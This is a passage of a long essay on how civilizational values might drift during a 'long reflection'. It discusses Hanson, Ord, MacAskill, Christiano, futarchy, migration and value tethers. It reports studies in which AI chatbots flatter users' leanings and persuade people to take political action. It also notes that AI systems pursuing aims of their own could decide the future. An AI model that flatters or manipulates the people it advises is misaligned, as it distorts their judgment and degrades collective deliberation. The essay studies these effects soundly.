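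A long reflection also needs someone to decide which choices are radical. Settling another galaxy clearly is, and making a new kind of sandwich is not. Genetically enhancing children is somewhere in between, because later generations could undo it, but only if they still wanted to and were willing to pay for it. If a civilization's values were drifting, its idea of what counts as radical would probably drift too.

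Some defenders of the long reflection point out that people lived in nearly static societies for most of history and could presumably do so again. That makes the proposal look more feasible, but it also supports Hanson's forecast that people would come to like such a world.

The opposite danger is that someone ends the reflection too soon. Stocker argues that it would be selfishly rational for a group to leave before the others if the first to explore the galaxy would gain enough. The more likely someone is to leave, the less anyone gains by waiting. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back for so long. Even without a race, hundreds of generations would have to choose to continue. If each had a 1% chance of giving up, a civilization would have only about a 1.8% chance of completing ten thousand years. For a 90% chance, the risk per generation would have to be about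 one in 3,800.

Any rule that made it harder to give up early would also make it harder to stop when the work was done. People might try to tell the two cases apart by asking whether they had found the answer, but a society that had come to love the search would have a motive to say no, and one tired of it would have a motive to say yes.

### Nothing urgent to do

Lukas Gloor considers a smaller version of the question in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He imagines someone who retreats to a comfortable place with unlimited time, a superintelligent adviser and simulations of other lives, to find out what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. Gloor argues that no way of setting up this retreat is neutral, because each design choice can affect the values she leaves with. The order in which she encounters arguments and the company she keeps may both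 matter.

A long reflection would lack competition. Gloor quotes Dai's remark that people now argue partly to show intelligence, loyalty or wealth. Without that motive, they might think more carefully. But competition may also stop people from adopting values they can't motivate themselves to act on day to day. Someone who decides she should give away nearly everything she owns will soon discover in everyday life whether she can live that way. During a long reflection, her values could become more extreme without that test.

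The retreat would also lack urgent causes. Gloor draws on an essay by Nate Soares about the desperation of people who see more terrible problems than they could ever solve, which leads some of them to build their whole identity around helping. In the retreat, with nobody to rescue and no need to hurry, reflection would feel less like a mission and more like finally writing the novel one had always planned. In a world without slavery, a woman who would otherwise have devoted her life to ending it might still believe it was wrong, but she would probably build her life around something else. She might also give less weight to suffering when she considered what the future should contain.

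The experiments on rare wrongs suggest that a secure civilization might not run out of urgent causes. When the worst research proposals became rare, students began to reject milder ones. Similarly, people who no longer saw slavery or hunger might feel just as desperate about smaller wrongs. Whether they lost their sense of urgency or turned it to smaller wrongs, their circumstances would have changed their values. Gloor says that losing urgent causes is neither good nor bad in itself.

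How much drift would matter depends on what correct values are. Gloor thinks that moral realism is probably false, and that people partly discover their considered values and partly create them by forming convictions. If someone repeated the same reflection several times and reached very different values, he would call her values under-defined, meaning that nothing about her settles which result is right. In his thought experiment, she can run simulations and compare the results. A civilization that reflects once, as a single community, would see only its own result, and could easily mistake values produced by its comfortable circumstances for values it had discovered.

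### Letting machines do the competing

Christiano's proposal is meant to get the benefits of reflection without first ending rivalry. He argues that competition pushes people to become whatever wins, while deliberation lets them become what they want to be. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt both war and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Instead, each could have AI systems that earn money, provide protection and fight if necessary while Alice and Bob work out what they value. When they were ready, they would tell the systems how to use the influence the systems had gathered. Alice and Bob could ignore the contest in the meantime because their own efforts would add so little to what the systems did.

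This resembles the groups Assadi describes, which compete now and pursue their real aims later, except that the people don't have to become good competitors. It depends on AI systems that reliably do what their owners want. If the systems had aims of their own, competition among them would determine the future, and human deliberation would not affect it.

Christiano favours the idea on balance, but he finds it frightening to remove the check that competition provides. If people's influence no longer depended on how well they thought, they could spend vast resources on projects that nobody really liked. A careful person would look for choices that would make her lose in open competition and ask whether she still endorsed them. He fears that most people are not that careful and would benefit from some outside discipline.

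The balance of power would also change while people were talking. At the start, when neither knows who will come out ahead, Alice and Bob might both promise to treat each other with respect. If they deliberate slowly while their machines race, one may become far more powerful before they agree on anything, and would then have less reason to make that promise.

Persuasion is harder still to separate from deliberation, because people need to talk to each other to think well. Bob can use the same conversation to help Alice understand something or to win her over. One reader of the proposal suggested that people who feared manipulation would deliberate only in small groups they trusted, and that these groups would then be unable to pass on what they learned. Another pointed out that in a strange enough conflict, Alice's AI might not know what she wanted and would have to ask her, so she would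 have to deliberate during the conflict.

If people think and argue largely to gain status and allies, Dai wondered, they might lose much of their reason to think once machines win those things for them.

Drift is a smaller problem for this proposal than for Ord's, because Christiano had in mind a period of ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation. He doubted that people would wait even that long. In the pull-and-noise model with no anchor and σ at 1 per century, a value typically moves by half a unit in 25 years, compared with 10 units in ten thousand years. Manipulation could change values much faster, so the proposal depends heavily on how AI systems affect the opinions of the people who consult them.

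### What AI advisers do to opinions

AI advisers can flatter people and still bring their decisions closer together, despite a common fear that flattery will drive people further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with someone or how much to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot flattered them, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported their leaning. After the chat, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than such people did without a chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

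A version told to flatter more was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supportive argument. It made people's choices converge less, but still left them no further apart than if they had not chatted at all. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the convergence came from learning. Choices converged about as much in moral tasks, but there the experiment could not show whether people had moved toward a better answer or only toward the chatbot's.

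We can judge a change of opinion without knowing the right answer by comparing it with the result of careful discussion. In a deliberative poll, researchers record the opinions of a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, talk in small groups and question competing experts. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took 65 proposals from four of these polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy and voting, and had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Most discussed a set of the proposals, while a control group talked about travel. On average, discussing the proposals tended to shift opinions in the same direction as the polls had. The control group showed no such relationship.

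The spread of opinion fell in the deliberative polls but rose slightly after the AI conversations, by about 0.1 points on a 0-to-10 scale, although the rise was not clearly larger than in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. Talking to a model seems to have given people some of the information a deliberative poll would have, but not whatever brings opponents closer when they meet. This is compatible with the finding of Conlon and Schwardmann, because they measured the distance between two groups with different initial leanings and used different tasks.

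For a long reflection, the most important result may be that Hewitt and colleagues found no robust differences in how the six models, each from a different company, changed people's views. Someone who consulted all six might think she had six opinions when she had something closer to one. In the random-copying model, a population that learns from a few sources drifts like a small population, even if those sources are excellent on average. A reader of Dai's post thinks moral progress came from a wide network of people with different blind spots who corrected one another, and worries that a few very prolific and repetitive AI systems could dominate that network.

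These models had no instructions to persuade anyone. In Christiano's scheme, rival groups would have strong reasons to build systems that persuade people. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments in which persuasive conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

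The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. People who learned more changed their attitudes more, but how much they learned had little to do with whether they signed. An AI system can therefore get people to act on a moral or political question without teaching them much about it.

The design of a conversation affects how people's opinions change. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued for their own opinion against an AI that opposed it softened their stance and thought better of their opponents. Others, who had to argue against their own opinion while the AI defended it, seemed less inclined to reconsider, perhaps because the AI argued their case so well. In an experiment described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), unanimous panels of AI advisers led people to conform and rely on them too much. A dissenting minority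 reduced this, but sharply divided panels left people confused and less accurate.

An AI's moral verdict may also carry more authority when the AI explains it. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), people who had disagreed with an AI that explained its moral judgments described trying to think more rationally, and one agreed that the AI knew more about morality than he or she did. People whose AI gave no such explanation did not treat it as a final authority. Slight evidence suggests that AI can also broaden moral thinking. In a pilot study of 29 people, *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), participants required to use AI considered more perspectives on an ethical problem, but not clearly more counterarguments.

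All these experiments measure the effect of AI on people. Over a longer period people also affect AI, because companies train new models on what users write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop. Many people keep gathering evidence about an unknown quantity and report their estimates to one AI adviser, which combines them and reports back. Each person treats the adviser's report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. The adviser then learns from her inflated confidence, and the next round inflates it further.

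Let N be the number of people plus the adviser, λ₁ the weight the adviser gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the adviser's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group settles on a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below that threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above it, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the errors of the first few rounds are never corrected. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. With billions of people, much smaller weights would be enough, but an adviser with more users would normally give each of them less weight. If the adviser's weights on all its users add up to 5, for example, the threshold is crossed when people give the adviser a weight of more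 than 0.2, regardless of how many people there are.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models. After the release of some new versions, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. In other cases it rose over time, possibly because people had found more uses for the models. The drops fit the hypothesis, but users may also have changed what they asked about because the new versions could do different things.

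In the model, everyone can keep measuring the unknown quantity, which is why a group that trusts its adviser less always finds the truth. People can check a claim about harvests this way, but the assumption may be too optimistic for ethics. If people have no comparable way to measure whether a duty to the dead is real, distrusting the adviser would keep their opinions varied but not bring them closer to the answer.

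## What could tie changes in values to reasons without rivalry for survival?

People who distrust their advisers may keep their opinions varied, but they still need some way to find out which opinion is right. Several writers have proposed anchors that might partly replace rivalry by pulling values toward a particular target, such as survival, the places people want to live, a number that a government measures, or present-day opinions. None of these targets is the same as correct values, so a civilization's values can stay close to an anchor's target and still be wrong.

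### Bringing selection back

The most direct remedy is to restore the conditions that, on Hanson's account, once made selection work. In *Our Big Oops* he considers breaking the world up into many small, insular groups with deep cultural differences, which he thinks would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. Reviving poverty, war and disease might also help, but with downsides he calls severe. In *The end of culture*, a later summary of possible fixes, he sets both aside as terrible or infeasible.

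Fragmentation would also not be enough for selection to work. Having more societies makes a harmful norm less likely to take over by luck, but only if the norm makes societies fail, shrink or lose imitators. If 200 societies never failed and never copied their neighbours, they would drift independently. Even if some did fail, selection could be too slow. At the lowest extinction rates in the earlier example, a better norm needed about 11,000 years to spread, longer than MacAskill's 10,000-year reflection. The evidence would come from ruined societies, and it would show only which norms help a society survive.

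Hanson expects human-level AI to earn Malthusian wages, barely enough to pay for running it, so competition among AI systems would be harsh. He thinks this would add to cultural selection only if the systems were free to develop cultures independent of human ones. But then selection would act on the AI systems' values, and human values would still drift unless people copied the AI systems. *The end of culture* suggests that drift might end soon after AIs replaced people throughout the economy, since capitalism already runs most of the AI world, but this would do little for people who had wanted to reflect on their values.

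MacAskill rejects survival as a target. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which Hanson quotes at length in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he denies that a society is morally superior because it has more children or a faster-growing economy. He is less consistent about rivalry. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) points out that MacAskill praises military rivalry for the inventions it produces, two chapters after warning that a war between great powers could lead to human extinction. Christiano suggests that states could keep some of the benefit without the danger by competing in safer ways, such as trying to be good places to live.

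### Letting people move

That kind of competition depends on people being able to leave. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* describes MacAskill's support for "fairly free migration" and for charter cities, which set many of their own rules and could try out unusual ways of living. He argues that when people leave one society for another, their move is at least some evidence that the new one is better for them. Because whole societies differ in their norms, migration can test norms that no individual could try alone. A society with bad norms would lose residents without having to be defeated in a war.

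Larks, who criticizes much else in the long reflection, accepts that people's decisions to move are a far more credible sign of what they want than what they say. Migration is a good sign of misery in particular. In the past, the ability of subjects to flee to the hills limited how badly an empire could treat them, and communist governments had to use guns to keep their citizens in.

Migration is a less reliable guide when one society lives off another. Larks imagines a slightly happier society that has few children and relies on migrants from a society that has many. Suppose each has 100 adults. Those in the fertile society raise 150 children, 50 of whom emigrate. Those in the happier society raise 50 children and take in the 50 migrants. Both populations stay at 100, and in every generation people move to the happier society. But if everyone adopted its way of life, humanity would halve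 each generation. Migration would also be misleading if a society attracted people with money it had begged or extorted from its neighbours.

MacAskill also wants to prevent any culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the others, and suggests international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Larks objects that such a cap would ruin the evidence migration provides. If the happier society could admit only 50 migrants per generation, it would admit 50 whether 60 or 60,000 people wanted to come. People might also rush to get in before the limit, as depositors do in a bank run, and if a country exceeded its limit through births, it is hard to see how the rule could be enforced without atrocities. MacAskill compares the cap to antitrust law, but Larks replies that antitrust law forbids only certain unfair ways of becoming a monopoly, not monopoly itself. A true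 parallel would forbid growth through slavery, for example, but allow it through births and immigration.

Officials could partly solve the problem by counting applications instead of arrivals, though applying takes little effort and is closer to saying one wants to move than to moving.

Even perfect records would show only where people prefer to live. That preference is probably a better target than survival, but it leaves out everyone who can't move, including animals, future generations and the neighbours whom a pleasant society exploits. Migration also rewards comfort, so if the main danger to a secure civilization is a steady push toward whatever people find comfortable, it could strengthen that push.

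### Tests from outside the discussion

Larks would rather rely on practical work and economic growth, which would continue alongside the reflection, so careless thinking would have bad consequences. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues more generally that thinking improves when something outside it acts as a critic, but only by becoming better suited to whatever the critic comes from. The commenter concludes that people should be careful about which critics they accept. An engineer whose bridge falls down learns about loads, but not whether it was wrong to build the bridge with forced labour. Practical work makes beliefs more accurate, but it improves values only to the extent that bad values rest on factual mistakes or bad logic.

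Another commenter describes a test that comes closer to ethics. A high-school student believes she wants to be a doctor because her parents would be proud of her. She trains for more than ten years, then discovers in her first month at work that she hates it. Society might likewise adopt a new ideal gradually, see how people live with it, and discuss the results before going further. This corrects ideals that sound better than they are, as long as someone is left to complain. In the commenter's extreme case, a civilization decides that only happiness matters and converts the whole universe into matter designed to feel pleasure, leaving nobody to notice that this was not what people had wanted.

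### Betting on policies

In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes a form of government that would test policies before adopting them. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law whenever betting markets clearly indicated that it would increase expected welfare.

Suppose a parliament is considering a four-day working week. In one market, people trade contracts that will pay according to the country's welfare score in ten years, but everyone gets their money back if the law fails. A second market works the same way, but refunds everyone if the law passes. If contracts cost 62 in the first market and 58 in the second, speculators seem to expect the law to add 4 points to the score, so the law passes. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by correcting it, and people who know little tend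 to lose money and leave. As evidence that such markets work, Hanson says they beat opinion polls at predicting American elections and beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that the gap between the two prices need not equal the effect of the policy. In the blogger's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. People buy contracts on each coin. The organizer flips only the coin with the higher price, pays a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin.

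Coin A is the better choice. But suppose traders expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. If it always lands heads, its buyers will collect a dollar. Because buyers of B can hardly lose, traders will pay almost a dollar for a contract on B and only 60 cents for one on A. An official who read the prices too early would pick the worse coin.

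In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices in this example are misleading, but says this happens only when information comes out after traders set a price and before officials decide. He would let people with inside information trade, and would announce the time of each decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as one of the options. When Bolton Bailey tried the coin game with real bidders, B's price rose far above A's, as Dynomight had predicted, but when the market closed the prices reflected the coins' real chances.

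Hanson's precautions seem adequate for a law, since a parliament can vote at a fixed hour, but they are less suited to a norm. No one decides at a set time that a society will become gentler with its children, and by the time a government acts, the change in opinion that led it to act may already be affecting the result.

Existing prediction markets offer little practice with such questions. In 2008, 19 economists urged American regulators to allow contracts on economically meaningful events, which they presumed would not include sport. Morrow (2026), in *Economists have long pushed for prediction markets*, reports an estimate that sport made up about 84% of a month's trading on Kalshi, one of the two leading platforms. Kalshi pointed to figures closer to half, which exclude parlays (combined bets).

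Investors also have little reason to join markets on policy. Hanania, in *Prediction Markets Need Prestige Signals to Fulfill Their Mission*, says an essay by Nick Whitaker and J Zachary Mazlish persuaded him that the obstacle is economic as well as legal. Traders in a prediction market can win only what others lose, and the platform takes a fee, so savers do better with shares. The problem is worse over the long periods in which values change. At a return of 3% a year, $100 becomes about $1,900 in a century. A trader who buys a contract for 50 cents when it is worth 60 can expect to turn $100 into only $120 over the same century. Organizers would have to subsidize the market heavily or invest the stakes until it settled.

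### Who chooses the measure?

A betting market can correct mistaken beliefs about how to raise a welfare score, but not the score itself. In *Culture As A Cruel Master*, Hanson says a world government tied permanently to a simple number, such as population, energy use or GDP, would probably prevent drift, but many people would object that it sacrificed other things they care about. A more complex measure, updated every few years to match people's current values, would drift along with those values. Hanson wants a fixed statement of values that people would still accept as roughly right after their culture had changed, but he finds it very hard to see what that could be.

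His favourite compromise, in *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, gives a weight of perhaps 30% to a distant goal that people could regard as sacred and that a collapsing civilization would never reach. His examples are the date when a million people live in space and the date when humans achieve immortality. The rest would go to ordinary aims like peace, income, respect and leisure. He thinks people might abandon a mundane goal once it demanded large sacrifices, but would suffer proudly for a sacred one. Early markets could estimate which goal and weight would most likely prevent collapse.

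Hanson would practise on companies first, although by his figures two-thirds of companies' attempts to change their cultures fail. Employees, customers and investors would trade linked bets on a firm's policies, its leadership, measures of its culture and its share price. Each person could bet on just the links they understood.

This might teach people a good deal about how cultures respond to policy. But a civilization has no equivalent of the share price that companies aim at. *The end of culture* lists three things humanity must do: learn to manage culture, build governments that can achieve the goals people set them, and come to value adaptation more. Hanson considers the change in values the hardest. If it happened, people could use markets to estimate how well small groups would do in future, and each group could reward its leaders when the estimate rose and dismiss them when it fell.

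So this remedy for drifting values would begin with a large change in values. It would also push values toward the same result as war and famine did, but with far less suffering.

### Keeping choices reversible

Christiano would let values change in any direction and restrict only people's ability to make them permanent. He is inclined to limit some kinds of binding commitment that AI systems could make possible, so that someone who had fallen for a bad idea could not force it on her future self or her descendants. He admits that this is paternalistic. He thinks totalitarianism is only a small part of the danger of making values permanent, though discussions usually focus on dictators, and he isn't sure that a worldwide democracy would be any safer in this respect.

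In the earlier example, the chance of permanent error after 400 generations was about 54%. If such limits reduced a mistaken civilization's chance of making its error permanent from 1% to 0.1% per generation, that 54% would fall to about 8%. But the civilization would still spend about a fifth of its time in error, because the limits wouldn't help it recover.

Somebody must also enforce them. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson doubts that this is a good trade. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that any central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself lock in values, probably much sooner than competition would. He suspects that many people want such a power because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values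 would lose out in competition.

Ord avoids some of this danger by preferring to remove traps rather than build a formal structure. In his comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he allows that people could do better than the present messy process, but fears that trying to formalize it would make it more likely to get stuck. He still needs an authority that can stop people from building a superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. But that authority could watch a limited number of laboratories and launch sites, whereas a ban on binding commitments would apply to constitutions, contracts, wills and the instructions people give to their AI systems.

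### A tether to the values of 2026

The commenter who described the reluctant doctor also proposes restraining drift directly, by having humanity promise in advance never to stray too far from the values it held in 2026. The commenter argues that if nearly everyone later adopted values that the people of 2026 would have hated, some all-consuming ideology would probably have taken over. But the commenter acknowledges that earlier civilizations would have used the same rule to preserve religious worship and the obedience of wives.

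MacAskill makes a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If the Nazis had won the war, he says, people today would be congratulating themselves on the moral progress that followed. He concludes that nobody should lock in present Western values either.

A tether need not be rigid, though, and the pull-and-noise model can show when a loose one would help. Suppose that reasons pull a value toward the correct point with a strength of 0.05 per century, and that a tether also pulls it toward its 2026 position. Random changes have a standard deviation of 1 per century, as before. The table gives the long-run error, meaning the average squared distance from the correct value:

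| Distance of 2026 values from correct ones | Reasons alone | With a weak tether (0.05) | With a strong tether (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 84 |

A tether to present values reduces random movement but also keeps values from reaching the correct point. If present values are nearly right, a strong tether is best. If they are moderately wrong, a weak one still helps a little. If they are very wrong, any such tether makes things worse. Nobody can tell which case applies, and most people in most centuries would have said their values were nearly right. A reasonable compromise might be to tether only the values that have survived the longest scrutiny from the widest range of people, such as the ban on murder, and leave the rest free.

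### Three anchors and a hen

Suppose people in a country disagree about whether farmers should be allowed to keep hens in cages. Migration, policy markets and a tether to present values would each provide different evidence.

If neighbouring societies had different rules, migration records would be poor evidence of whether people preferred to live where farmers used cages, because most migrants would probably care more about wages and housing than about hens. An experimenter could give the hens a similar choice, between a cage and a yard, and measure how hard they would work to get out. This would be good evidence of what hens want, but it would not establish how much those wants should count.

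A policy market would make the disagreement more precise. In a country of 60 million people and 40 million hens, traders might expect a ban on cages to cost each person $10 a year, or $600 million in total. If the welfare measure ignored hens and the ban brought people no benefit, the market would reject the ban. The market would support it if the measure valued the improvement in each hen's life at more than $15 a year. Opponents who had claimed that a ban would ruin the country might have to give up that argument. But the representatives who wrote the measure would have decided, before trading began, whether the improvement was worth that much.

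A tether would be based on the opinions of 2026, and these conflict. Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* observes that people condemn cruelty to animals and also pay for it, in both cases because society expects them to. A tether to what people say might lead to a ban on cages, while a tether to what they buy would keep the cages in use. A further comment distinguishes wanting something beforehand, enjoying it at the time and approving of it afterwards. Shoppers may want cheap eggs and disapprove of how farmers produce them, and no survey can settle which of these attitudes is the value worth preserving. Whichever it was, the tether would reflect only what people thought in 2026, just as one fixed in 1700 would have reflected the opinions of people who paid to watch dogs attack a chained bear.

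### Can an anchor correct a basic moral error?

If people keep hens in cages because they believe hens feel no pain, better science can correct that belief. If they object to caging dogs but not hens, and can name no relevant difference, an argument can expose the inconsistency. But a basic moral error would remain even if people knew every fact and reasoned perfectly. Suppose someone understands exactly what a caged hen feels, has consistent values, and doesn't care. Practical work, betting markets and experiments could all function perfectly without giving him any reason to change his mind.

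Whether he is mistaken depends on what correct values are. If they are the values people would endorse after good reflection, and his indifference would survive it, he is not mistaken. Anchors that correct people's factual beliefs and reasoning would then be enough, provided that people also had a fair process of reflection. If there are moral truths independent of what people would endorse, he may be badly wrong, and something would have to move him toward those truths without starting from his existing values.

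Commenters on *The Long (Self-)Correction* debated this using an example from arithmetic. Someone tries to find the prime factors of an enormous number, discovers 2 and 7, and finds nothing more in a hundred years of careful searching. He used the best method he knew, but his answer is still wrong. Another participant replied that a number has the same prime factors however anyone looks for them, whereas on some views of ethics the result of reflection is itself the goal. Even if moral truths do exist, people who hear of a missing one can't check it the way a mathematician can check a missing factor by dividing.

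MacAskill considers reason, reflection and empathy the most important ways of improving moral views. Of these, empathy looks like the best hope for correcting a basic error. A farmer might stop caging hens after vividly imagining life in a cage, without hearing any new argument. But part of what he gains may be factual knowledge of what the hens go through. People also feel empathy readily for a puppy and hardly at all for a fish, so it may bias them toward whatever resembles them.

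The abolition of slavery is perhaps the best historical test case. MacAskill wants to explain why people who benefited from slavery turned against it, so he emphasizes Benjamin Lay, an eccentric eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against it. He notes that enslaved people had resisted throughout history without producing a successful abolitionist campaign in earlier slave societies. Schliesser objects that this account treats abolition as a change of heart and neglects revolution, war and payments to slaveowners. The account leaves out Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, and Abraham Lincoln.

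Neither account clearly shows people correcting a basic moral error by reflecting. Quakers already believed that there was something of God in everyone, so Lay may have corrected their reasoning by showing them that owning slaves contradicted this belief. Revolt and war could end slavery without persuading slaveowners of anything, but force does not generally favour the right side. The American slave states took up arms in 1861 to keep slavery.

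Even so, the revolt in Haiti suggests a way that a secure civilization could tie its values to reasons without war. It could give people harmed by a norm the power to refuse it through votes, courts or the right to leave. This might correct a basic error even if the people who benefited from it never saw that they were wrong. It would fail for anyone unable to refuse, including hens and future generations, unless others spoke for them. The society would also have to decide first whose refusal should count, since burglars would refuse the law against burglary if they could. If it was wrong about who matters, it could make the same mistake in that decision.
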